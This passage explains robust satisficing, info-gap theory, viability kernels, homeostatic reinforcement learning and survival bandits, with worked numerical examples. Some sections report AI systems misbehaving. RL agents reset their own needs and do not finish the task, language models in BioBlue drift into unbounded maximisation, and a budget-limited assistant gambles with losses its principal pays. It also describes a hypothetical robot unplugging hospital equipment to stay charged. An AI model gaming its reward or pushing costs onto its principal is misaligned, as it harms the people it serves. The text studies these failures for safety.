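Taking the worst case over a set of distributions offers no protection against an outcome to which they all give a probability of zero, such as drawing a green ball from Ellsberg's urn. Hansen and Sargent's agent has the same weakness, because a model that allows an outcome the reference model rules out has infinite divergence from it, so the opponent can never choose that model. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can leave more about the environment unspecified, but the agent still needs a space of possible observations and at least one hypothesis that the environment satisfies.

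Theories of unawareness deal with agents whose list of possibilities is incomplete. In the "reverse Bayesianism" of Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013), an agent that discovers a new outcome lowers the probabilities of the old ones but keeps their ratios the same. If it had given red, black and yellow one third each, and then discovers green and gives it 10 percent, the other three fall to 30 percent each.

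Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that a discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. A green ball might mean that somebody has refilled the urn. If so, the agent should no longer trust the figure of 30 red balls, and the ratios should change.

An agent can also suspect that its list of possible outcomes is incomplete before anything surprises it. In later work, Karni and Vierø let the agent reserve some probability for an outcome it can't describe. The agent must also assign that outcome a utility, which it can't work out without knowing the outcome's consequences. A low utility makes the agent avoid unfamiliar actions, and a high one makes it seek them out.

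## Robust satisficing: meeting a target under the widest range of models

In robust satisficing, an agent sets a target, works out how wrong its best model could be before each option would miss that target, and chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error. The agent doesn't have to decide first how wide a range of models to consider, as it would if it compared worst cases. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed the best-known version, info-gap theory, which engineers have used for problems such as making buildings safe in earthquakes.

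### How info-gap theory works

Ben-Haim (2000), in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, builds the method from four parts:

1. The agent makes a best estimate of whatever it is uncertain about, which may be a number, a curve or a probability distribution.
2. It surrounds the estimate with a family of sets Q(h). Q(0) contains only the estimate, and the sets widen as h, the horizon of uncertainty, increases, so each contains all the smaller ones.
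3. A reward function R(a, q) gives the result of option a if the truth is q.
4. The agent chooses a required reward, τ.

The robustness of an option is then

ĥ(a, τ) = the largest h for which min R(a, q) ≥ τ, taken over every q in Q(h)

If the option would miss the requirement even when the estimate is exactly right, its robustness is zero. The agent doesn't have to say how large h could be.

Suppose a farmer expects 600 millimetres of rain, at which maize would earn €50,000 and sorghum €35,000. Each millimetre above 600 adds €200 for maize and €50 for sorghum, and each millimetre below subtracts the same amount. If Q(h) contains every rainfall within h millimetres of 600, the worst case for maize is 50,000 − 200h, so its robustness is (50,000 − τ)/200. The same reasoning gives (35,000 − τ)/50 for sorghum.

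| Required income | Robustness of maize | Robustness of sorghum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 150 mm | 300 mm | Sorghum |
| €30,000 | 100 mm | 100 mm | Tie |
| €33,000 | 85 mm | 40 mm | Maize |
| €45,000 | 25 mm | 0 mm | Maize |

A higher requirement can never increase robustness, because any rainfall at which a crop earns €33,000 also earns the farmer at least €30,000. Ben-Haim proves that robustness strictly falls as the requirement rises if the reward changes continuously. It reaches zero when the farmer requires exactly what the estimate predicts, since any shortfall in rain would make her miss the requirement. An agent that relies on its highest forecast therefore has no allowance for error, and the optimiser's curse makes that forecast likely to be too high.

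The ranking reverses at €30,000 because maize has the higher forecast income but loses more for each millimetre of error in the rainfall forecast. A farmer who needs little can afford to give up some expected income for protection against drought, but one who needs €33,000 can't.

The agent can also choose its requirement after seeing how much robustness each level would allow. In one of Ben-Haim's examples, a manufacturer's costs may be higher than estimated, and the greatest possible robustness is proportional to 1 + 0.5/τ, where τ is the required profit. Halving τ from 1 to 0.5 raises this expression from 1.5 to 2, while halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it from 3.5 to 6. Halving the required profit therefore adds more robustness when that profit is already low.

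The same sets can be used to find the smallest surprise that would bring a windfall. Maize would earn €60,000 with 50 millimetres more rain than expected, while sorghum would need 500 millimetres more. Protecting against failure often, but not always, reduces the chance of unexpected success.

Ben-Haim calls an info-gap model "one possible quantification of Simon's 'bounded rationality'". He points to Simon's remark that the non-rational side of behaviour can enter a model as limits on the area of rational adjustment. The model's sets represent limits on what the agent knows, but Simon was equally concerned with limits on computation, and an info-gap agent has to find the worst case of every option at every horizon of uncertainty.

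### When robustness improves the chance of survival

Robustness measures how large an error an option can withstand, but not how likely such an error is. Ben-Haim, in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, works out when the more robust of two options is also the one more likely to meet the requirement. He calls meeting the requirement "survival", because a foraging animal that loses too much energy dies.

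In the farmer's case, the more robust crop is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities. If she needs €20,000, maize fails when rainfall is below 450 millimetres and sorghum fails when it is below 300, so sorghum earns enough in every year that maize does. The ranking would be the same if she had estimated rainfall of 700 millimetres instead of 600.

Ranking options by the size of error they can withstand can mislead when some estimates are more uncertain than others. Suppose an investor needs a return of 2 percent. Fund A has an estimated return of 8 percent and fund B of 6 percent, so A can withstand an error of 6 points and B only 4. But if the returns follow bell curves with standard deviations of 10 points for A and 2 for B, A meets the requirement 73 percent of the time and B 98 percent. Measuring h in standard deviations corrects the ranking, giving A a robustness of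 0.6 and B a robustness of 2.

Ben-Haim's main theorem covers both cases. It requires the reward to depend on a single uncertain number and to move in only one direction as that number rises. Many uncertainties can count as one if only their total matters, as with the value of a portfolio. The theorem also has some technical conditions, such as that the sets widen without sudden jumps. Greater robustness then means a greater probability of survival if and only if the sets are "coherent" with the true distribution, meaning roughly that they reflect how the agent's choice changes the uncertainty it faces. The investor's second measurements reflected this change, but her first did not.

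An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can't check for coherence. Ben-Haim answers that agents whose sets happen to be coherent survive more often, so learning or natural selection will favour such sets even if the agents are unaware of it. This is plausible for an animal that looks for food every day in much the same place, but it is little help to someone making an unfamiliar decision once. Ben-Haim himself shows that greater robustness doesn't always improve the chance of survival.

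### Minimising fragility

Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, turn the idea into an optimisation method that works directly from data. Let P̂ be the distribution that gives equal weight to every past observation. The decision-maker sets a target cost τ, at least as high as the lowest average cost possible under P̂, and then chooses the decision with the smallest κ for which

E_P[cost] ≤ τ + κ × Δ(P, P̂), for every distribution P

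Here Δ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it stays finite when a distribution gives probability to outcomes that never occurred in the data, so the guarantee also covers those outcomes if they are on the list of possible outcomes. κ, which Long and colleagues call the fragility, limits how quickly the average cost can rise above the target as the true distribution moves away from the data.

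Ordinary robust optimisation instead minimises the worst-case cost within a fixed distance of the estimate. Long and colleagues compare the two methods using a supply problem in which ten villages may each need up to 100 units of medicine, but the best estimate is that they need none. A unit costs €1 if ordered in advance and €2 in an emergency.

If the supplier guards against every pattern of demand totaling at most 400 units, the best order is zero. Emergency supplies then cost at most €800. Ordering x units for each village would cost up to €800 + 2x, because all the demand might come from four villages, leaving the stock in the other six unused. But if the limit is 600 units or more, the best order is the full 100 units for every village.

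With robust satisficing, a target of €200 leads to an order of 20 units for each village and a fragility of 1.6, compared with 1.8 for ordering nothing. The order rises smoothly with the target. Ordering 20 units each isn't better in every case, since it costs more than ordering nothing if fewer than five villages need 100 units and the rest need none.

Long and colleagues also simulated a chain of 20 shops, where a unit cost 10 in advance and 30 in an emergency. They gave the planner only five past observations of demand and tested each plan on 10,000 new ones. Robust satisficing had lower costs than robust optimisation, both on average and in bad cases. The improvement was larger than chance would explain but modest, since the average costs they plot for all the methods lie between roughly 4,900 and 5,200.

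In a second simulation, an investor with 30 past observations of ten shares wanted to limit her average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases to 10 percent. When she maximised the average return on past data subject to that limit, the corresponding loss on new data was 25 percent. For the same average return, robust satisficing often had smaller losses than robust optimisation. With 300 observations and the same limit, the two methods performed about equally well. If equal weights meet the return target on past data and satisfy the loss limit, they are the least fragile choice. This is one reason the 1/N rule can be sensible for an investor with a low target.

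Long and colleagues argue that managers will find a target cost easier to set than a distance between distributions. When they greatly increased the possible demand at each shop, the best distance changed considerably, while the best target, as a percentage of the lowest cost on past data, stayed about the same. They did not rule out problems where robust optimisation would do better.

### Two settings for the same decisions

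Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, report a 2025 result by Wang and others that the two methods have the same family of solutions when the cost function is convex. So for any target, there is a distance that gives the same decision.

The target may still be easier to set, as the village example shows. Suppose the supplier limits the average total demand under the true distribution instead of the total in each pattern. At a limit of exactly 500, every order from 0 to 100 units per village has the same worst-case average cost, €1,000, so the limit gives no reason to choose the order of 20 over the others. A slightly different limit leads to an order of 0 or 100.

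Li and colleagues compare how well the methods perform when conditions change after the agent has learned from data. Suppose an ordinary optimiser's loss can rise by 2 for each unit that the true distribution moves. Under robust optimisation with a distance of 8, the loss does not rise over the first 8 units, but can rise by 2 for each unit after that. Robust satisficing might instead halve the rate to 1 from the start. If the distribution moves by 8, the loss can rise by 0 under robust optimisation and by 8 under robust satisficing. If it moves by 30, the loss can rise by 44 under robust optimisation and by 30 under robust satisficing. Each method also adds a fixed amount to the loss for being cautious.

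Li and colleagues find that robust optimisation does better when the agent knows how large the change will be but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the agent knows the direction but seriously underestimates the size. In their simulations of a supply network with rising demand, the advantage of robust satisficing shrank as ordering in advance became more expensive, and robust optimisation did better when the planner overestimated the rise.

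### Uses in machine learning

In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) use the method to combine several trained classifiers. Some classifiers are very accurate on familiar data but get much worse when the mix of categories changes, while others are less accurate but steadier. The method weights each classifier so that the combined error meets a target on familiar data and rises as slowly as possible as the mix changes.

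They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reverses Hansen and Sargent's calculation. Hansen and Sargent fix the penalty θ and calculate an option's value, whereas here the agent sets a target value and finds the smallest θ at which the option meets it. The firm's product launch, worth 3.80 at θ = 10, therefore has a fragility of 10 for a target of 3.80, and of 20 for a target of 4.38. The safe contract, worth 4, has a fragility of zero for the lower target and can't meet the higher one.

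Cetinkaya and colleagues tested the method on four sets of text, including online comments and news headlines. They report that it consistently outperformed several established methods for handling changed data, one of which minimises error on the worst-affected group. Their theory covers changes in how common each category is, but not in what the texts within a category look like.

Other recent work applies robust satisficing to different kinds of learning. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to decisions that depend on a statistical forecast. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies it to learning by trial and error when an adversary interferes, and *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) applies it to classification.

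### Sniedovich's objections

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has campaigned against info-gap theory for years and calls it a "voodoo" decision theory. In *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*, he argues that anyone can rewrite a satisficing problem as an optimisation problem by giving options that meet the constraints a value of 1 and the rest 0, which is Simon's two-valued payoff. Info-gap theory itself maximises robustness. Sniedovich thinks the useful question is what to optimise and what to treat as a constraint.

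He also objects to the claim that satisficing is more robust than optimising. A small car may be the best choice for a holiday in Paris and useless for a race across the Australian desert, but this doesn't show that optimising is a mistake, because the driver chose the car for Paris. An agent that cares about robustness can include it in what it optimises.

Sniedovich's best-known objection, developed in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), is that info-gap theory examines only the neighbourhood of an estimate the agent has reason to distrust. Suppose a quantity could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 and the estimate is 50. Option A fails only between 55 and 60, and option B fails everywhere above 70. A has a robustness of 5 and B has a robustness of 20, so the agent chooses B, even though A works over more than 99 percent of the range and B over only 7 percent.

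Ben-Haim's survival theorem partly answers the objection. In the farmer's case, more rain is better for both crops, so neither can fail in a small range near the estimate and succeed further away. The ranking didn't depend on the estimate. The theorem doesn't cover options A and B because A's result gets worse and then better as the quantity rises. The objection is therefore strong in general but doesn't apply to every use of the method.

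Sniedovich also argued in *Wald's Maximin Model* (2008) that info-gap theory is just a form of the worst-case rule that the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. Ben-Haim accepts that the two are closely related. An observer can always describe a robust satisficer's choice as a worst-case choice by picking a suitable horizon of uncertainty, and can describe a worst-case choice as robust satisficing by picking a suitable requirement.

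But he points out that a decision-maker with both a horizon and a requirement may choose differently under the two rules. Suppose the farmer thinks her rainfall estimate could be off by up to 120 millimetres, and she needs €33,000. Sorghum has the better worst case, €29,000 compared with €26,000 for maize, but neither meets her requirement. Maize meets it down to 515 millimetres of rain and sorghum only down to 560, so she should plant maize. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but an agent that knows what it needs better than it knows how large the errors could be still has a reason to start from the requirement.

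### Is it a good rule for policy?

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines a different version of robust satisficing, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed for long-term policy. Analysts run a computer model under many combinations of assumptions and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them. One study compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mixture of both under 1,611 combinations. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that the method is too new to have a record of success with decisions whose effects take decades to appear, so the case for it has to rest on argument.

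The main reason to use robust satisficing is that the choice of policy should not depend on a single set of assumptions. Maximising expected utility under a best guess makes the choice depend on one probability distribution, and the worst-case rule makes it depend on the most pessimistic one. Robust satisficing judges a policy by how many distributions it is acceptable under.

However, counting distributions requires some way of weighting them. If the weights are probabilities, the agent still relies on probabilities. Suppose it regards 20, 50 and 80 percent as equally likely values for the chance of a drought. Their average is 50 percent, and the agent could maximise expected utility using that figure instead.

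Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that the distributions may together describe a rightly imprecise opinion, rather than being rival candidates for the truth. In that case, a weighting of them isn't a probability. But supporters of the method often describe the true probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that one of the distributions is correct. Analysts who count possible futures instead of distributions also can't give this reply, since exactly one future will happen.

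Info-gap theory, which Mogensen and Thorstad leave aside, avoids counting by measuring distance from an estimate. It has a related difficulty when several quantities are uncertain. If the farmer is also unsure of the price of maize, she has to decide how many cents of error in the price count as much as a millimetre of error in the rainfall.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why an agent should count the distributions under which a policy is good enough, rather than those under which it is best. They compare the distributions to voters. Suppose 40 percent favour a tax and 60 percent favour a mixture of taxes and subsidies. If the ballot offers two similar mixtures and each gets 30 percent, the tax wins. Robust satisficing avoids this vote splitting in the same way as a ballot that lets voters approve every policy they find acceptable.

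This argument supports a fixed standard for what is acceptable. Lempert's group usually measures regret instead, so adding a policy can change which others count as acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard also suits catastrophes better, since a planet too hot for life is a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. They don't claim to have shown that robust satisficing is the right rule, because voting methods that use no threshold might be better.

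### Two ways of using a target

Simon's agent uses its target to decide when to stop searching, whereas a robust satisficer uses it to rank all the options it has, which saves no search. For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that Simon's arguments about the effort of searching support Lempert's rule. They also note that a rule permitting any acceptable policy might permit one that is worse than another in every possible future. An agent can avoid this by eliminating such policies in a separate step.

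The two methods also need different information: Simon's rule needs a list of what could happen, while info-gap theory needs an estimate and a scale for its errors. Simon's traveller took the train to the airport because an accident could make the taxi too slow. Suppose an info-gap agent has the same limit of 90 minutes and expects the taxi to take 40 minutes and the train 67.5. The taxi could take 50 minutes longer than expected and still meet the limit, but the train only 22.5, so the agent would take the taxi. It would choose the train only if its range of possible taxi times widened much faster than its range of train times as the assumed uncertainty grew.

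An agent could combine the methods by setting minimums for both robustness and the result, then taking the first option that meets them. If the farmer wants €20,000 even when rainfall is 120 millimetres below her estimate, she can plant maize without considering sorghum.

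## Keeping essential quantities within bounds

The farmer's target applies to a single harvest. To go on farming, she also has to keep her savings, seed and health above some minimum year after year. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called such quantities essential variables. An animal lives only while its temperature, blood sugar and other essential variables stay within limits, and Ashby argued that behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there.

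### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to show that a system can learn to keep its essential variables within limits without a model of its surroundings. He described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). Each of its four units had a needle whose position controlled the electric current the unit sent to the others. The currents a unit received moved its own needle, so a disturbance to one unit could spread through the machine and either die away or push the needles to the ends of their ranges.

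Each of the four units in Ashby's homeostat kept the same settings while its needle stayed near the centre. If the needle moved too far, a switch changed the unit's settings arbitrarily and kept changing them until the needle came back. Each switch had 25 positions, so the machine had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. The search stopped at the first combination that kept all four needles within their limits. If Ashby then reversed some of the wiring, the needles usually swung out again and the search restarted.

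Much like a satisficer, the homeostat tried options in turn and kept the first that passed, without using probabilities or utilities. But blind trial and error becomes very slow when many parts have to be right together. Suppose one setting in ten suits each of four units. The machine needs 10,000 trials on average if all four must be right at the same moment, but only about ten per unit if they can settle separately.

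The homeostat also detects a bad setting only when a needle leaves its limits. That does no harm to a needle, but an animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it, so it needs some way to tell beforehand which states will lead to trouble.

### The viability kernel

Jean-Pierre Aubin formalized this idea in *Viability Theory* (1991). The designer first specifies the safe states, in which every essential variable is within its limits. The viability kernel is the set of safe states from which the agent can stay safe forever. A safe state lies outside the kernel if every course of action from it eventually breaks a limit. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, describe this as the difference between dying and death. A dying organism is still within its limits but is certain to cross one, and death occurs when it does.

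If the number of states is finite, a simple procedure finds the kernel. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, uses it in this form:

1. Start with all the safe states.
2. Delete every state from which no available action keeps the agent inside the remaining set.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to delete.

Each round except the last deletes at least one state, so the procedure must end. From any remaining state, some action leads to another remaining state, so the agent can continue indefinitely. The procedure never deletes a state from which the agent could stay safe forever, because some action there would always keep the agent inside the set.

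Take a robot in a corridor with a charger at one end. Every step uses one unit of charge, and so does waiting anywhere except at the charger. The robot fails if its battery is empty while it is away from the charger. All other states are safe, so at first the only condition is that a robot away from the charger has at least one unit left. The deletions then go as follows:

| Round | States deleted | Reason |
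|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit left, 2 or more steps away | The next step empties the battery short of the charger |
| 2 | 2 units left, 3 or more steps away | The next step leads to a state deleted in round 1 |
| 3 | 3 units left, 4 or more steps away | The next step leads to a state deleted in round 2 |

The pattern continues up to the battery's capacity. The remaining states are those in which a robot x steps from the charger has at least x units. A robot with five units that is six steps away will keep running for a while, but it can no longer reach the charger.

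The kernel protects only the quantities that the designer has listed. This robot could stay viable forever by unplugging a hospital's equipment to use the socket, unless the designer also listed the equipment's power supply as an essential quantity. Viability doesn't solve the problem of an incomplete objective, though the designer can add a limit without weighing it against the others.

### When the agent can't be sure what will happen

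The robot's rule assumes that each step uses exactly one unit. If a headwind could raise this to two, the robot should plan for two and turn back while it still has 2x units. Research published in 2026 handles such uncertainty in several ways.

The strictest requirement is that the agent can stay safe whatever happens. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) defines the kernel as the largest set of states that the agent can stay inside under every disturbance the model allows. Tsiokos also requires every outcome with a probability above zero to stay inside the set. This works for the headwind, because its effect has an upper limit. But if the robot's wheels may slip, a step can use a unit of charge without moving the robot. The wheels could slip every time until the battery is empty, so no amount of charge guarantees a return. The deletion procedure then removes every state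 away from the charger, and the robot can never leave. An agent that plans for the worst case over too wide a set of models has the same problem.

An agent can instead seek a guarantee for a limited number of steps. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a series of sets, where the k-th set contains the states from which the agent can almost surely stay safe for the next k steps. As k grows, the sets shrink towards the kernel. A robot with slipping wheels and ten units of charge is certain to last nine more steps but has no guarantee of lasting forever. The method learns the sets one after another, using labels that mark each state as viable or not.

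Another possibility is to accept a small chance of failure. If the wheels slip on one step in ten, a robot three steps from its charger has these chances of getting back:

| Charge when it turns back | One trip | 100 trips in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 72.9% | Practically none |
| 5 units | 99.1% | 42% |
| 8 units | 99.998% | 99.8% |

A few spare units make the robot very safe on any one trip. But like Simon's animal in the maze, it faces the risk again each time, and if the chance of failure never falls, it will eventually fail. A probabilistic requirement therefore needs a time limit. Here, the robot can meet a requirement to stay safe for 100 trips with a probability of at least 99 percent.

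These calculations also need the right probabilities. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent that must learn its model from experience. The method looks for ways of acting that keep the agent, with high probability over a set period, in states that are safe and where the model's uncertainty about what will happen next is low. As this uncertainty falls in more situations, the agent gains more freedom. The method protects the agent in the real world only to the extent that the model's low-uncertainty predictions are accurate. For example, if a robot has learned to drive on dry floors, its model may make wrong predictions about a wet floor and still assign them low uncertainty.

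### Turning needs into rewards

An agent can use the kernel to identify which states to avoid, but an animal also has to learn where and when to look for food. Reinforcement learning explains how an agent can learn to collect rewards by trial and error, though researchers usually decide what counts as a reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed deriving the rewards from the body's needs.

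Each internal variable hᵢ, such as temperature or water, has a set point hᵢ*, its ideal level. The drive measures how far the whole body is from its set points. In a later review, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give it as

d(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ᵐ)^(1/n)

where H is the list of internal variables and m and n are constants that determine the shape of the function. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

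reward = d(before) − d(after)

Suppose water is the only need and the drive is the square of the shortage (m = 4 and n = 2). If an animal is four units short, drinking two units cuts the drive from 16 to 4, which gives a reward of 12. If it is two units short, the same drink gives a reward of only 4. If it has no shortage, the reward is −4, because too much water is also a deviation.

The animal is also risk-averse. When it is four units short, two units for certain are worth 12, while an even chance of four units or none is worth 8 on average. Yoshida and colleagues show that whenever m > n > 1, the formula implies this risk aversion, greater rewards for a more deprived animal, and smaller rewards for relieving one need when another is pressing.

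### Why collecting these rewards keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises its rewards also minimises its deviation from the set points. Let d₀ be the drive at the start and d₁, d₂ and so on the drive after each step, until the agent reaches its set points after T steps and the drive is zero. A discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The total discounted reward is

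(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, multiplied by a further γ, with a plus sign. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The agent can't change d₀, so it can increase the total reward only by reducing the total discounted deviation, which is the sum in the last brackets.

Suppose an animal's drive equals its water shortage, the animal is four units short, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Drinking all four units at once earns a reward of 4. Drinking one unit per step earns a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44. Drinking slowly also leaves the animal three, two and then one unit short, which is a discounted deviation of 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61. Subtracting this deviation, weighted by 1 − γ, from the initial shortage gives the same total, 4 − (1 − 0.9) × 5.61 = 3.44.

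The result depends on discounting. If γ were 1, every route to the set point would earn exactly 4, including one on which the animal nearly died of thirst before drinking, so the rewards would give it no reason to hurry.

Because the agent adds up deviations over time, it may accept a larger deviation now to avoid more deviation later. Yoshida and colleagues compare this to fever, in which the body moves away from its normal temperature to fight an infection. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an animal heard a bell shortly before each exposure to cold. It learned to start shivering at the bell, and the heat it gained offset the cold that followed.

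### A different objective, still maximised

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is therefore a way of choosing an objective for a maximiser. The agent still looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total, but the total measures closeness to a set of targets. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) treats homeostatic regulation and satisficing as objectives that a general optimisation method can pursue. The paper's agent keeps a running total of its past rewards to track how far it is from its target. After training on the video game Pong, one such agent could finish with various scores that the researchers specified.

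An agent that is rewarded for keeping a quantity near a target has one less reason for extreme behaviour than an agent that maximises the quantity. Unlike an agent that maximises food, a homeostatic agent loses reward by eating too much. But an agent that maximises closeness to its target can always try to get a little closer. A heating system rewarded for keeping a room at exactly 20 degrees has a reason to correct 19.99 degrees, and to install another sensor in case the present one is slightly wrong. If it only has to keep the room between 18 and 22 degrees, it can leave the temperature at 19.99.

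An agent that minimises total deviation can also cross a limit that viability requires it to stay within. Suppose the agent dies if its deviation ever exceeds 5. On one route its deviation is 6 for one step and then zero, and on another it is 2 for ten steps. With γ = 0.9 the discounted totals are 6 and about 13, so the agent takes the route that kills it, unless the designer has built death into the reward or made the drive rise very steeply near the limit. Keramati and Gutkin's result is about the total over time, so it doesn't guarantee that deviation stays within the limit at every step.

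### Learning to reset the needs

The total reward in this theory has an upper limit because each reward is a fall in the drive. An agent that starts with a drive of 0.75 can't earn more than 0.75 in total, however often its needs return and it relieves them. Researchers including Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö have suggested that bounded objectives of this kind are safer to optimise, because an agent has less to gain from extreme actions. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether the limit also stops an agent from exploiting the reward.

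The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid within 640 steps. It earned a reward between 0.1 and 1 for reaching the goal, depending on how quickly it got there. The agent also had three artificial needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75. In half the training runs, the agent had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

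An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, whether or not it uses the reset. Metoyer calculated the earnings from routes on which the agent resets its needs once or twice and still goes to the goal. On each of 200 sampled layouts, the best such route earned at least 1.46. An ideal maximiser would therefore use the reset and complete the task.

The agents that Metoyer trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, did not. They learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, and they learned to do so in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

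The agents' behaviour stayed close to random rather than fixating on the reset. When needs grew slowly, they used the reset on 6 to 10 percent of steps, less than the 14 percent expected if they had chosen among their seven actions at random. Yet this was enough to keep their needs low and to collect 93 to 96 percent of the largest possible reward from satisfying them. Metoyer's explanation, which the study didn't test, is that the constant small rewards for relief drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

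Charging for each use of the reset solved the problem once the charge was high enough:

| Charge per reset | Runs that learned the task | Share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Under the same training settings, agents with no artificial needs learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, compared with all 20 for agents with needs but no reset. Needs therefore helped learning when the agent could satisfy them only by acting on the world, but hindered it when the agent could satisfy them directly.

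When needs grew quickly, many agents without a reset also failed by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. At one growth rate, 18 of 20 runs ended this way. This satisfied the need to pick things up but left the other two needs unmet. In the runs with the fastest growth, the agents lost far more reward than they gained. No run in the second task ended this way.

Metoyer recorded predictions before each main round of training, and 9 of the 23 failed. One failed prediction was that agents would keep resetting their needs at a penalty of 0.1. The study used two simple tasks and essentially one version of one algorithm, so a learner that explored differently might have avoided the problem. Still, the study shows that limiting a reward can remove the incentive to abandon a task without ensuring that a learner will complete it.

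In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and colleagues looked for failures of homeostasis in language models. At each of many steps, a model read a short text report about simulated quantities and decided what to do next. In some tasks it had to keep one or more quantities near their targets. The models often did this well at first, then drifted into increasing a quantity without limit, or pursued one objective and neglected the rest. Once this started, they usually didn't recover. Their early success suggests that they understood the instructions, and it also means that a short test could easily have missed the problem.

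### Budgets that can run out

Money is an essential quantity for a trader, who has to stop trading once it is gone. Researchers study such cases as survival bandits, which are bandit problems where each reward or loss changes the agent's budget and the agent must stop if the budget reaches zero.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, work out how this affects an agent that only wants to maximise its total expected reward. An agent with a budget of b can't lose more than b, so a reward R counts for it as

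max(−b, R)

The value of an action is the expected size of this limited reward plus the expected value of continuing, which is zero if the budget has run out:

value of action a = E[max(−b, R)] + E[value of continuing with the new budget]

An agent cannot lose more than it has left, so it ignores any loss beyond that and becomes reckless. But ruin would also end all its future rewards, which makes it more cautious. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the agent has and how long it expects to go on.

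In their main example, the budget is a person's patience with an AI assistant. The assistant can ask a vague question, which always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with a probability of 90 percent and loses 20 otherwise, and a very detailed answer earns 10 with a probability of 95 percent and loses 100 otherwise. If the person's patience stands at 10, the options compare like this:

| Action | Average reward | Average reward if losses stop at 10 | Chance of continuing |
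|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 | 90% |
| Detailed answer | 4.5 | 9 | 95% |

The moderate answer has the highest average reward, and an assistant with a large budget of patience would choose it. With a budget of 10 and one exchange left, the assistant chooses the detailed answer, because it treats a loss of 100 as a loss of 10. In the last exchange, the moderate answer is best only when the budget is above 50.

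If many exchanges remain, the assistant is cautious with the same small budget. Suppose continuing is worth 200, whatever the budget. The detailed answer brings in 8 more now than the vague question, but it carries a 5 percent chance of losing the 200, an average loss of 10. The assistant therefore asks vague questions and builds up patience slowly. In the calculations by Jarne Ornia and colleagues, it stops taking the risk at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 exchanges.

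The agent's objective has no term for risk. An observer who saw only its choices might conclude that it liked gambling on some days and feared it on others, although it maximised the same expected total throughout.

### When somebody else pays the rest

The agent usually acts for a principal, a person or company that may have to pay the losses the agent ignores. If a trading program runs up debts larger than its account, the program stops but its owner still owes the money.

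Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculate the gap in a simple coin game. A player starts with $1 and plays three rounds. A silver coin always pays $1. A gold coin pays $10 or loses $10 with equal probability, and a player who runs out of money must stop. The player's best plan starts with gold and gains $5.88 on average. A principal who must cover all losses gains only $0.25 on average from that plan, but would gain $3 if the player chose silver every time. With ten rounds, the player's best first choice is silver, because going broke early would forfeit too many later rounds.

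Making the punishment larger doesn't help. The assistant with a budget of 10 treats a loss of 1,000 the same as a loss of 100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest raising the reward for outcomes that the dangerous action can't produce. In the last exchange, a bonus of more than 8 for the neutral reaction to a vague question would make the assistant ask one. This works because vague questions and detailed answers never lead to the same reaction. If every action could lead to the disaster, no bonus could rule it out. Even where the method works, the principal has to reward outcomes it doesn't much value, and the agent may find a way to exploit the bonus.

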